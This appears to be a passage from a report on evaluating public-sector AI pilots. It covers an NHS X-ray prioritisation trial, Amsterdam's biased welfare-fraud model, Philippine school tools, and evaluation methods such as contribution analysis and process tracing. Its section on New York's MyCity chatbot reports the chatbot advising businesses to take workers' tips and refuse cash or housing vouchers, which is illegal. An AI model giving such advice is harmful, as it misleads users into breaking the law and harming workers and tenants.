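A separate trial tested whether moving suspicious X-rays up the queue helps patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care, from five trusts. The software ran every day but reordered the queue only on randomly chosen weekdays. The median time to a report was 34 hours on those days, compared with 47 hours without prioritisation. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days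 with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", such as the scan and the clinic appointment.

The trial team advised against using AI to reorder the queue for these patients. Three months later, in June 2026, ministers announced another £20 million to extend the X-ray tools to every trust by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* describes the technology as "proven" and cites early data showing an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. This wording leaves it unclear whether both figures cover the same kind of case. Civil Service World's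 *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG, gives both as times for abnormal cases. Even so, other changes in the trusts could distort a before-and-after comparison like this.

The government also expects more patients to start treatment within 62 days of referral. The trial gives little reason to think faster reports would achieve this, since the median time from X-ray to treatment was 76 days with prioritisation and 72.5 without it.

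The expansion could still turn out well if the AI catches cancers that people miss. The trial did not test this, because staff had the AI's findings in both groups. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that was classified as normal in the radiology report but abnormal by the AI. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was classified as abnormal by both. But the AI and the radiology report differed on 30 per cent of all X-rays, and when experts reviewed most of these, about four in five showed nothing that needed action. Finding the missed cancers earlier would therefore require a lot of extra checking.

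According to the KPMG article, NHS England designed the fund to avoid small trials. This helped the AI spread but made its effect on patients harder to measure.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2021 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications for further investigation. The city wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights. It later shared several versions of the model, and the model's results for real applicants, with journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, who investigated the model.

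The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that agencies use, has an entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot. The city trained the model on past applications, using 15 pieces of information, and an employee checked its output. The pilot's stated purpose was to find out whether this way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam.

To test a model like this for bias, analysts can compare how often it wrongly flags people in different groups. If, for example, it flags 30 of every 100 migrants whose applications are in order, but only 20 of every 100 such Dutch-born applicants, it is biased against migrants by this measure. The first version of Smart Check treated some groups unfairly, including migrants and men, according to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a newsletter by Mark, a technology speaker. The city responded by reweighting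 the training data, which means giving some past cases more influence on the model than others.

The register entry lists the city's bias analysis as one advantage of the new approach. But when the city tried the revised model on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women. City officials concluded that the model was still not fair and effective, and the city dropped it.

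Reweighting can balance a model's mistakes between groups on past cases but not on new ones, because the new applicants may differ from the old. Only a trial on live applications can reveal this, and it has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. If a model wrongly flagged 27 per cent of 300 women and 20 per cent of 300 men, the difference would barely be statistically significant. Evaluators also need to investigate a sample of the applications that the model did not flag, to estimate how many problems it missed.

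According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had by then put "a vast amount of time and money" into the project. That makes its decision to stop more impressive, and the pilot served its purpose. The result does not show that caseworkers choose more fairly without a model. They may have biases of their own, and a city can find out only by testing their decisions the same way.

Amsterdam could inspect and change Smart Check because it had developed the model itself. Agencies that buy a finished product often can't. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026) describes a workshop where British council staff discussed how hard it is to learn how a supplier built its system or where it is likely to fail.

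### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City kept a chatbot online for almost two years after reporters showed that it gave illegal advice. Mayor Eric Adams's administration released it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together.

In 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, told shops they could refuse cash, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in New York. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Adams promised to fix the problems, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers, added warnings and apparently limited what people could ask.

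The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a recording of a panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, said that government must not lose people's trust "even one time". On the same recording, the co-founder of a company that worked on the chatbot recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" That attitude helps a project get through approvals like those that slowed the hospitals, but it also makes people less likely to reject the project.

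In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope from business rules to city services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) concluded that the chatbot was still in beta testing and still did not consistently give accurate answers. The technology office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations, along with their findings on project management and contracts.

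The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to close the chatbot. In January 2026, while looking for savings to help fill a 12-billion-dollar budget gap, he called it "functionally unusable". A member of his transition team had suggested it as a possible cut after seeing the newsrooms' reports. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, and its web page said that the "beta test has ended". The city kept using AI, and by July the mayor was facing calls both to expand its use and to restrict it, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

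Building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, and it is unclear how much the city spent running it. MyCity as a whole had cost more than $100 million by October 2025, through contracts and orders with about 50 suppliers, and the technology office wanted another $81 million. Closing the chatbot therefore saved very little, as Mamdani acknowledged.

The pilot was stalled for more than two years but stayed open to the public. The city called it a test and expanded it, even though its known problems were a good reason to shrink or stop it. It closed because of an election, a budget gap and press coverage. A less embarrassing system with the same weaknesses might still be running.

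The reporters' tests showed that business owners should not rely on the chatbot, but they don't provide an error rate, because reporters look for questions it gets wrong. The city could have estimated one cheaply by having its lawyers write a few hundred typical questions with correct answers and put them to the chatbot after every change.

### Two school projects and institutional readiness

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) describe two AI projects in a large, unnamed national school system. All three work at the AI research centre of the Philippine education department.

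The first tool estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team visited a school, collected data and built an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools took over six months longer because the team had to negotiate approval and access at several sites, and the school calendar limited when it could visit. The tool has since reached about a dozen schools.

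The second tool analyses recordings of children reading aloud to identify those at risk of falling behind. It replaced a project that the team abandoned because the necessary data did not exist. The tool is now in a limited pilot, and internal reviewers' conditions for going further include limits on who can see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, parental or other consent where required, and a plan for continuing the work when leaders change.

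Legara and colleagues draw on these projects to propose a framework called institutional alignment readiness, which uses five dimensions to judge whether a particular institution is ready for a particular system.

- **Institutional and operational compatibility:** Someone has clear authority to approve the system, and it fits the staff's routine and the service's calendar. The photo tool, for instance, needs to be ready when the school year starts.
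- **Data ecosystem maturity:** The institution can collect, share and label data that represent the people the system will serve.
- **Human oversight capacity:** Qualified people have the time and authority to check the results and act on them. Flagging a child does little good if the school has nobody to refer the child to.
- **Fiscal sustainability:** There is money for running, maintaining and retraining the system after the pilot.
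- **Regulatory alignment readiness:** The institution has settled the legal basis for using the data, how to obtain consent, and how people can challenge a result.

The dimensions depend on one another. In the photo project, the team had to establish the legal basis for sharing children's data before it could collect enough of it. The framework therefore doesn't add up their scores. A serious gap, such as no legal right to share the data, may stop a project, while a shortage of trained staff may only limit it to a small pilot. The assessment ends with one of four ratings: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for wider use.

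These questions are useful to ask before a pilot starts. Legara and colleagues' claim that the two projects stalled for "institutional rather than technical reasons" is less certain. The photo tool's training data came from too narrow a range of schools. Until someone tests the tool on children from other schools, nobody can know whether it works for them, and that is a technical question as well as an institutional one. The reading project may not have stalled at all. It is under review because it has to meet written conditions before it can expand, although it could still be delayed indefinitely if nobody sets a date for meeting them.

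The two projects can't be used to test the framework because it was derived from them. The paper acknowledges this and calls for independent teams to try the framework in other countries and services.

### Applying NASSS to the hospitals

Ramsay and colleagues based their hospital study on the NASSS framework, which Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017 to explain why health technologies so often fail to last. NASSS stands for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. An assessor rates each of seven domains as simple, complicated (with many parts, but predictable) or complex (unpredictable and hard to break into separate tasks). The more domains are complex, the less likely the technology is to become routine.

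The ratings below are a rough application to the hospital programme, based on the evaluators' findings.

| Domain | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Complicated | Doctors often find lung cancer late, and a diagnosis takes several steps after the X-ray. |
| Technology | Complicated | The products had passed national checks, but engineers had to connect them to different local systems. |
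| Value | Complex | Quicker reports help patients only if scans and appointments follow, and results differed between trusts. |
| Adopters | Complicated | Most staff liked the tools, but some senior clinicians worried about who would be responsible for a missed case. |
| Organisation | Complex | Networks chose the products but lacked authority over their trusts, which varied in staff time and expertise. |
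| Wider system | Complicated | National funding and guidance helped, but losing suppliers challenged the decisions. |
| Change over time | Complex | Trusts were still adjusting the tools, many could not monitor them well, and one had to stop when its supplier went bankrupt. |

NASSS covers some risks that the readiness framework could miss. Legara and colleagues focus on the institution that receives a system and leave the supplier's reliability for later work, so a trust could have been well prepared on all five of their dimensions and still have lost its AI when the supplier failed. NASSS also covers whether the technology is worth having, which mattered more in the hospitals than the late contracts did.

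Neither framework is a reliable forecast. The hospital programme has three complex domains and so seems hard to scale up, yet ministers have decided to extend it to every trust. The NASSS assessment may still prove correct, because the £20 million comes from the same special fund as the first £21 million, and trusts will have to pay from their regular budgets when it runs out. NASSS ratings, like the design–reality gap in older digital projects, are also easier to assign once the assessor knows the outcome.

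### What field studies can and cannot establish

The hospital trial and the field study complement each other. Woznitza and colleagues measured the effect of a prioritisation tool that hospitals had already installed, so their trial doesn't show how long it takes to buy and connect one. A health ministry that relied on the trial alone would probably have underestimated the time and staff it needed. The field study documented the delays and the staff's enthusiasm, but only the trial showed that quicker reports had not sped up diagnosis.

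Field research can also help explain a trial's result. The Nuffield Trust evaluators saw better outcomes in trusts without serious shortages of CT scanning, which fits Woznitza's account of the bottleneck. Researchers can also combine the two methods. For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a team visited hospitals and interviewed staff as part of the same trial.

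Some of the most important facts in these cases would not appear in any trial. One network could not sign its own contract, a school calendar ruled out months of data collection, and a chatbot lasted only until a new mayor needed to save money. Officials can plan for these problems once they know about them.

It is much harder to show that such a problem decides whether a pilot succeeds. The hospital programme is expanding despite late contracts, incompatible IT, slow approvals and overworked staff. New York's chatbot reached the public quickly but failed. Amsterdam had money, time and a model it could inspect, but it still stopped, for good reason. Because the hospitals also had slow approvals, the school projects alone are not enough to show that slow approvals prevent scale-up.

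Two government offices in Brasília also reported success with AI, despite having no budget for it and strict limits on what data staff could enter. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes how staff used free versions of commercial chatbots. After a 20-hour course and other changes, the average time to process a case fell by 18 per cent in one office and by half in the other. Gomes concludes that lack of training was the main barrier to adoption.

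That conclusion is too strong, because neither office had a comparison group, and the first office's baseline year included an emergency batch of cases that staff worked through holidays to finish. Gomes also designed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed one of the two official reports on the results. The two examples do show that an office can report gains without a budget for AI, so a lack of money need not stop every project.

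Who takes part in a field study can also distort its results. Two hospital networks did not join the English evaluation, one because it had entered the programme late and the other because it was having severe difficulties with the AI. The researchers therefore missed what may have been the worst case. They also mostly interviewed people closely involved in the work, and acknowledge that they may have missed colleagues with a lower opinion of it.

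Researchers can learn more from a large programme because its sites differ. NHS England could record when each of the 66 trusts signed its contract, obtained its approvals and first used the AI, and whether it had a project manager or shared IT. Researchers could then check whether the trusts with project managers did start using the AI sooner. Some doubt would remain, because a trust that can spare a project manager probably has more staff overall. To settle it, NHS England could pay for project managers in half of the trusts still waiting for the AI, chosen by lottery, and compare how long the two halves take to start using it.

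## Theory-of-change evaluation and how it tests a claim

NHS England could select hospital trusts by lottery and compare them with the rest because it had dozens of trusts. A single national programme does not allow this comparison, so evaluators test each link in its theory of change instead. This approach also suits programmes that aim to change a whole system, or that work through many partners whose efforts overlap.

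### Where the method came from

By the mid-1990s, American foundations were funding programmes that tried to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs in poor neighbourhoods all at once. A neighbourhood might receive about half a million dollars a year, and residents helped run the programme. The work differed between neighbourhoods, and a factory closure could easily outweigh anything a programme achieved. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators test the assumptions behind these programmes as well as their results.

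Weiss illustrates the idea with job training for disadvantaged young people. For the training to work, they have to hear about it, sign up, attend regularly and learn something useful. Employers then have to hire them, and they have to stay in the job. Weiss lists 15 such assumptions. If each step lost only one person in ten, about a fifth of those who started would reach the end (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21), so it is not surprising that such schemes have small effects. One in San Diego, which policymakers considered a great success, raised employment by about 6 percentage points after two years, and some of that gain later faded.

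The remedy depends on which step fails. If most trainees finish the course and employers then turn them down, better teaching won't help much.

Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), give several reasons for using such methods. The programme may already be running when the evaluation starts, it may cover the entire population, or using a lottery to choose who benefits may be unethical.

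### A theory of change for an incident-reporting scheme

Suppose a government gives an agency a three-year grant to run a public scheme for reporting AI incidents in hospitals. If a hospital's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, the hospital reports it. The agency investigates, warns other hospitals that use the same product, and sends its findings to the health regulator. The founders hope the regulator will eventually make hospitals retest such products after every software update, and that the scheme will get a permanent budget.

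The chain starts with an activity (running the scheme), followed by outputs (reports and alerts), then changed behaviour in hospitals, and finally a lasting rule and budget.

| Link | Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency opens the scheme, and hospitals report incidents | Staff recognise AI errors and don't fear punishment for reporting them | Complaint files at 20 hospitals contain many AI incidents, almost none of which the hospitals reported |
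| The agency turns reports into alerts | Reports are detailed enough, and suppliers helpful enough, for investigators to find the cause | Investigators can't find a cause in most cases |
| Hospitals act on the alerts | Each alert reaches someone with the authority to act | Three months later, most hospitals with the product have changed nothing, or had made the change before the alert |
| The regulator uses the findings to write the retesting rule | It has the legal power, and had not already decided | A draft containing the same rule is older than the scheme's first findings |
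| The finance ministry puts the scheme in the regular budget | The ministry thinks the rule needs a steady supply of reports | The grant ends and the next budget contains no money for the scheme |

The third column matters most. A link such as "the scheme raises awareness of AI risks" would be useless, because the agency could cite almost any newspaper article as proof.

Naming the people involved and their reasons also helps. *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) recommends stating who does what and adding a "because" clause that explains why one person's action leads to another's. "The findings influence the regulator" then becomes "the regulator's lawyers use the agency's case reports because they need documented examples to defend the rule against objections from suppliers". An evaluator can ask the lawyers about that. HM Treasury also advises evaluators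 to work out why each step might fail. In this scheme, for instance, a supplier's contract might forbid hospitals to disclose faults.

A programme can also work by more than one route. Suppliers may test their products more carefully because they fear being named in an alert. Patients would be safer even if every hospital ignored the alerts. An evaluator who had followed only the hospitals would wrongly call the scheme a failure. Weiss recommends tracking several routes and dropping one only when the evidence shows that it has stopped producing effects.

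### Measuring system change

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of the scheme's success, because it can rise either when AI does more harm or when staff report more of it. Even if the scheme worked, a perfect national count might barely change. Weiss calls such population-wide figures "sticky". If alerts halved incidents in hospitals that account for 5 per cent of the total, the national count would fall by only 2.5 per cent, which is easy to miss among ordinary yearly changes. Other events also affect the count, and nobody knows in advance how soon an effect should appear.

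Evaluators learn more by measuring the budgets, rules, roles and routines that make up system change, once before the scheme opens and again a year or two after the grant ends.

- **Budget:** the share of the scheme's running costs that comes from the regular budget.
- **Rules:** whether the retesting rule is in force, and how often the regulator checks that hospitals follow it.
- **Roles:** the share of hospitals where handling AI incidents is part of somebody's job description, and where the post survives the departure of the first person to hold it.
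- **Routine practice:** the share of software updates, in a random sample, for which the hospital has a test record dated before the update went live.

The last of these is the hardest to fake and probably the most useful, because a rule can be in force for years without changing what hospitals do.

None of these measures shows that patients are safer. Whether the evaluator has to show this depends on earlier research. Weiss notes that people who evaluate stop-smoking programmes don't need to prove again that giving up smoking is good for health. Similarly, the evaluator could rely on a high rate of retesting if good studies had already found that retesting catches dangerous faults, but would otherwise have to check that link too.

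### Contribution analysis

If all four measures improve, the government still needs to know whether the scheme contributed. The evaluator John Mayne began developing contribution analysis in 2001 to answer this kind of question. Befani and Mayne describe six steps, which would apply to the retesting rule roughly as follows.

1. **Set the question.** Did the scheme help to bring about the rule, and how sure does the government need to be? The evaluator also lists other possible causes, such as a newspaper investigation or a similar rule abroad.
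2. **Write the theory of change**, with its assumptions, its risks and the part that those other causes may have played.
3. **Gather the existing evidence**, such as the agency's records and research on older reporting schemes.
4. **Assemble the "contribution story" and look for weak points.** The records might show that hospitals sent reports and the agency published findings, but not that anyone at the regulator read them.
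5. **Collect new evidence on the weak points**, for example by interviewing the officials who drafted the rule and asking for their memos.
6. **Revise the story**, and collect more evidence if it is still weak.

The evaluator can claim that the scheme contributed to the result if the theory is plausible, the agency ran the scheme as planned, the expected steps happened, the assumptions held, and other influences either can't explain the result or are included in the explanation.

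The claim is modest. Perhaps the regulator had wanted the rule for years, the newspaper made it politically possible, and the scheme supplied the documented cases. The scheme then made a difference if the other two factors would not have been enough to produce the rule without it. An evaluator does not have to show that the scheme would have been enough by itself.

Ruling out other influences is the hardest condition to meet and the easiest to neglect. Evidence that every step happened doesn't show that each step caused the next one. For example, the regulator could receive the agency's findings in March and publish a rule in June, even though it had already chosen that rule in January. Contribution analysis gives evaluators a sensible order of work, but it doesn't help them much in judging how much a particular memo or interview proves. Befani and Mayne therefore suggest combining it with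 process tracing, a method for explaining single cases.

### Process tracing

In process tracing, the evaluator works out what evidence each possible explanation would have left behind, then looks for it. In a **hoop test**, the evaluator looks for evidence that is almost certain to exist if the explanation is true, so its absence counts heavily against the explanation. In a **smoking-gun test**, the evaluator looks for evidence that is unlikely to exist unless the explanation is true, so finding it counts heavily in favour.

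Befani and Mayne apply both tests to an invented programme that trains teachers to support girls better. Two years later, girls' test scores have risen. But a local garment factory that employed girls may also have closed, giving them more time to study. The factory explanation passes its own hoop tests only if the factory really closed, it employed many girls, and those girls gained free time instead of housework or another job. If the factory is still open, the evaluator can drop that explanation. If both explanations pass, the evaluator looks for smoking guns, and may find that both causes contributed.

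Beach and Raimondo describe how the World Bank's evaluation unit used process tracing to find out whether a Bank report on the problems of a middle-income country had influenced later reforms. The evaluators could not interview the national officials involved, but they found that the head of state had cited the Bank in a speech and that a later reform document contained ideas and wording characteristic of the Bank's report.

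A think tank in the country had put forward similar ideas, which at first looked like a rival explanation for the reforms. The evaluators compared successive drafts to see where each idea first appeared. Many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's earlier papers but appeared in the Bank's early drafts and then in the think tank's later report. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had influenced the reforms partly through the think tank. The work is careful, but the evaluation unit belongs to the Bank, and outsiders can't check the findings because the published account doesn't name the country.

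#### The arithmetic

Evaluators can quantify such evidence with Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a belief. Suppose an evaluator of the reporting scheme starts with a probability of 0.4 that the scheme caused the rule change. The evaluator then finds an internal memo that predates the first draft of the rule and cites the agency's case reports as the reason for the rule.

If the scheme did cause the change, the chance of finding such a memo might be 0.3, since officials often don't write down their reasons. If it did not, the chance might be 0.02. The updated belief is:

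(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ [(0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.02)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.132 ≈ 0.91

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar cases, the scheme caused the change in 400, and 120 of those have a memo. It did not cause the change in the other 600, and 12 of those have a memo. The scheme was therefore responsible in 120 of the 132 cases with a memo, or 91 per cent.

If the evaluator searched and found no memo, the belief would fall only from 0.4 to 0.32, because the memo was unlikely to turn up whether or not the scheme caused the rule. In a hoop test, failing to find the evidence changes the belief more than finding it does. Suppose the regulator's drafting team would almost certainly have received the agency's findings if the scheme caused the rule (0.95), but might well have received them even if it did not (0.6). Learning that the team received the findings raises the belief only from 0.4 to 0.51, while learning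 that the team never received them lowers it to 0.08.

All the inputs can be disputed. The table shows how the answer changes when the evaluator has found the memo but people disagree about what it proves.

| Starting belief | Chance of the memo if the scheme caused the rule | Chance if it did not | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
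| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

The chance of finding the memo if the scheme was not responsible deserves the most attention. Few people could be sure whether it is 2 or 10 per cent, yet the choice moves the answer from 0.91 to 0.67. A sceptic could reasonably argue for the higher figure, because officials often cite whatever evidence is to hand to support decisions they have already made. The evaluator could check this by reading the memos behind 50 of the regulator's earlier rules and counting how many credit a source that played no real part. Even if only one did, a true rate of 10 per cent would still be just about possible.

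A second piece of evidence helps only if it is independent of the first. Another memo of the same strength, from an official who had not seen the first one, would raise the belief from 0.91 to 0.99. If the second official had copied the first, the new memo would add nothing. Weak evidence can also add up. Four independent pieces, each twice as likely to appear if the scheme was responsible as if it was not, would count for slightly more than the original memo.

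Beach and Raimondo generally advise against printing such numbers in final reports, and offer a scale of phrases instead. On that scale, 0.91 is "almost certainly" and 0.67 is close to "probably". The phrases avoid false precision, but they hide the assumptions from readers. Evaluators could use the phrases in the main text and put a table like the one above in an appendix.

### Comparing settings and cases

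A national scheme is a single case, but it works through many hospitals, and evaluators can learn from the differences between them.

Realist evaluation examines what works, for whom and in what circumstances. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* (2025) gives its formula as "Context + Mechanism = Outcome", where the mechanism is the reason people respond as they do. Suppose nurses report a chatbot's mistakes in one hospital, where managers treat errors as a chance to learn, but keep quiet in another, where managers discipline whoever was on duty. If fear of blame explains the silence, letting nurses report anonymously should increase reporting much more in the second hospital than in the first. If reporting rises equally in both, or in neither, the explanation is probably wrong.

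The Treasury recommends theory-of-change evaluation for pilots and for programmes that a government plans to expand, because officials need to know what to adapt in new places. But it takes a lot of time and expertise, and may not provide an estimate of the average effect.

**Qualitative comparative analysis** looks for combinations of conditions that are associated with success. According to the Treasury, it works best with about 10 to 50 cases, and researchers have used it to study what makes digital reporting on rural water supplies succeed. For the incident scheme, an evaluator might record whether each of 24 hospitals had a safety officer for AI and a contract that let the hospital change the product's settings. The results might look like this.

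| AI safety officer | Contract allows changes | Hospitals | Acted on the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 7 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| No | No | 5 | 0 |

Seven of the eight hospitals with both conditions acted, compared with two of the other 16. Neither condition seems to have much effect alone, and an evaluator who studied them one at a time could miss this. The two hospitals that acted without both conditions are worth visiting because they may have found another way to act.

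These are still only associations, since well-run hospitals may have both better contracts and better responses to alerts. The method also becomes unreliable if the evaluator tries too many conditions. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, more than the number of hospitals, so some combination will nearly always appear to explain success.

### Can the method prove a programme wrong?

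Critics say that evaluators often write causal chains so vague that nothing could refute them. Weiss warned from the start that theories could be "too general and loosely constructed" for a clear test. Five years later, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, reviewed six published evaluations and found that the evaluators did not always explain how the data related to the theory. Some of the evaluations were still useful because, among other things, they identified unnecessary parts of a programme and showed how hard it was to expand successful pilots. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, reports that the approach had become common but that people often used it simplistically.

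A theory of change is sometimes vague for political reasons. Stating a programme's assumptions clearly gives its opponents something to attack, and partners who disagree about its purpose may prefer wording that covers everyone's view. An agency that wants a real test has to risk both criticism from opponents and open disagreement among partners.

A more serious objection is that evaluators can choose evidence to fit the story. They usually know the outcome before they start, and the programme's own staff are often their main source. Current practice in contribution analysis could make this worse. *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which evaluators keep moving between theory and evidence. According to a World Bank article on the guidance, the revised theory becomes the "explanation of change". Revision is sensible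 when the aim is to understand what happened, but an evaluator who adjusts a link to match the interviews and then cites the same interviews as confirmation has not tested the link.

The best protection is to record predictions in advance. Before looking at any of the regulator's files, the evaluator of the reporting scheme would write down which documents should exist, which would refute the claim, and roughly how likely each one is. If the theory changed later, the evaluator would date the new version and test it on evidence that did not prompt the change. This evidence could come from the same case, such as emails nobody had read when the theory changed. HM Treasury's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (2026) notes that many practices that make evaluations more transparent suit qualitative as well as statistical work.

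Evaluators also need to investigate rival explanations as thoroughly as their own. If they conduct ten interviews at the agency and make one phone call to the newspaper, the evidence will nearly always favour the agency's explanation. Contribution tracing, which combines process tracing with Bayes' theorem, is meant to prevent this. Evaluators hold a "trial" of the claim, in which "critical friends" argue for the other explanations. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, developed the method because earlier theory-based methods gave evaluators no guidance on how strongly their data supported a claim. They used it to evaluate a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The trial works only if the critical friends know enough to make a good case and don't depend on the programme for money.

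These precautions do not show how large an effect was, and the Treasury's annex acknowledges that no theory-based method gives a precise estimate of this. The 0.91 in the example is the evaluator's confidence that the scheme caused the rule change and does not measure how many patients the rule protected. A government could be almost certain that a scheme had made a difference even if that difference was too small to justify the cost. Beach and Raimondo add that tracing one case is a weak basis for predicting what would happen elsewhere, so they recommend comparing two or more.

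Where a link involves many people or offices, a randomised trial can supply the missing number. The agency could hardly delay urgent safety warnings, but it could send less urgent alerts to 100 randomly chosen hospitals a month before sending them to another 100. If 40 hospitals in the first group made the change within that month, compared with 10 in the group still waiting, the alerts raised the share of hospitals that acted by about 30 percentage points. The regulator writes the retesting rule only once, for the whole country, so evidence on that link would still have to come from memos, drafts and interviews.

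## Evidence on public programmes for AI safety and shared AI resources

Real programmes for AI safety and shared AI resources offer much less evidence than the imaginary incident-reporting scheme, where the example supplied whatever memos the evaluator needed. Four such programmes are a British test scheme for medical AI, Britain's public records of government algorithms, New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools, and an American programme that gives researchers computing power.

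Evidence on such programmes can reach three levels. Outputs are what a programme produces directly, such as reports, grants or hours of computing time. Changed behaviour means that companies, officials or researchers act differently because of the programme. Reduced harm means that fewer people are injured or unfairly turned down. For shared computing, the equivalent is useful research that nobody could otherwise have done. All four programmes have figures for outputs, but only the New York law has much evidence of changed behaviour, and none has good evidence at the third level.

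### A test scheme for medical AI

In Britain, software intended for a medical purpose counts as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices under rules written mainly for products that stay the same after approval, but an AI product may change with every update. In April 2024 the agency opened the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which developers and officials work out how the rules apply to real products. The aim was to find out which rules need to change.

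The AI Airlock pilot ran until March 2025 and produced four case studies, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). For the second phase, the agency chose seven candidates from 51 applications, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). One was Tortus, whose software listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The Airlock team examined when such a tool goes beyond note-taking and starts to influence the diagnosis, at which point it may need stricter regulation.

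All seven candidates took part in workshops, and some also tested their products on data. The agency calls part of this "real-world" testing, but the tests used old or synthetic records, and the products were not used in patients' care. The work still produced useful warnings. Products built on language models could drift beyond their stated purpose without active guardrails. Users also tend to check a system less carefully once it has been right many times, so human review may become a weaker safeguard over time.

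Woodnewton, a research firm hired by the agency, evaluated the second phase by interviewing and surveying participants and watching some of the sessions. Satisfaction was high, but participants consistently wanted clearer guidance from the regulator. One said the real value would come "when the learnings from Airlock are translated into guidance and regulation". After two years, guidance on which updates a manufacturer can agree with the regulator in advance was still only a recommendation. The agency has some reason to wait, because a national commission is due to propose a new framework for AI in healthcare in 2026.

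Developer satisfaction is a weak measure of a safety scheme, because developers might enjoy two years of access to the regulator even if no rule changed, or resent a scheme that exposed a dangerous flaw in their product. The evidence therefore covers only outputs and some signs that the agency's own staff learned from the work.

The Airlock has continued beyond its pilot. The health department will pay £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to Health Business' *MHRA secures funding to expand AI testing programme*. The third phase will therefore have more time than the second, whose participants found six months too short. However, the scheme could still end when the award runs out in 2029 if the agency doesn't fund it from its regular budget.

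### Public records of government algorithms

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use in decisions. Each record names who is responsible, describes the system, and lists its risks and what the organisation has done about them. Readers could use a record to question a system that looks unsafe or unfair.

The OECD counted 131 British records in its 2026 report, compared with more than 1,300 in the Dutch register, although the Netherlands has about a quarter of Britain's population. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, has a central list of almost 170 government uses of AI. These lists cover different kinds of system and organisation, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many British systems have no record.

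To judge how complete a register is, an evaluator needs to know how many systems should be on it. The National Audit Office's 2023 survey is too old and too narrow to provide that number. An evaluator could instead draw a random sample of 200 government software contracts, find out which involved a system that needed a record, and check whether one existed. If 80 needed a record and 20 had one, about a quarter of such systems would be on the register. The sample would miss systems that officials built themselves.

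New York City has a similar problem with its agencies' own AI. In 2026 state auditors found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report what they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report contained a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies have become more open or simply that they use more AI.

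Even a complete register prevents harm only if somebody reads a record and acts on it. A record can also be falsely reassuring, as Amsterdam's entry for its welfare-fraud model was. The British standard has gone from an experiment to a requirement, and the government has updated it since 2024. But the British evidence covers only outputs, since the 131 records do not show whether any public body changed or dropped a system as a result.

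Britain is nevertheless ahead of most countries. In the OECD's survey, only six of 36 countries (17 per cent) had an open register of algorithms. Fourteen (39 per cent) required a risk assessment before the government put an AI system into use, and 11 (31 per cent) audited systems afterwards. The EU's AI Act may have raised these figures since the survey.

These percentages count safeguards that exist on paper, so a country that requires risk assessments is part of the 39 per cent even if its ministries complete hardly any. Thirty of the 36 countries also had an oversight or advisory body for AI, but these bodies mostly wrote guidance, and fewer carried out audits or enforced rules.

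### New York's bias audits

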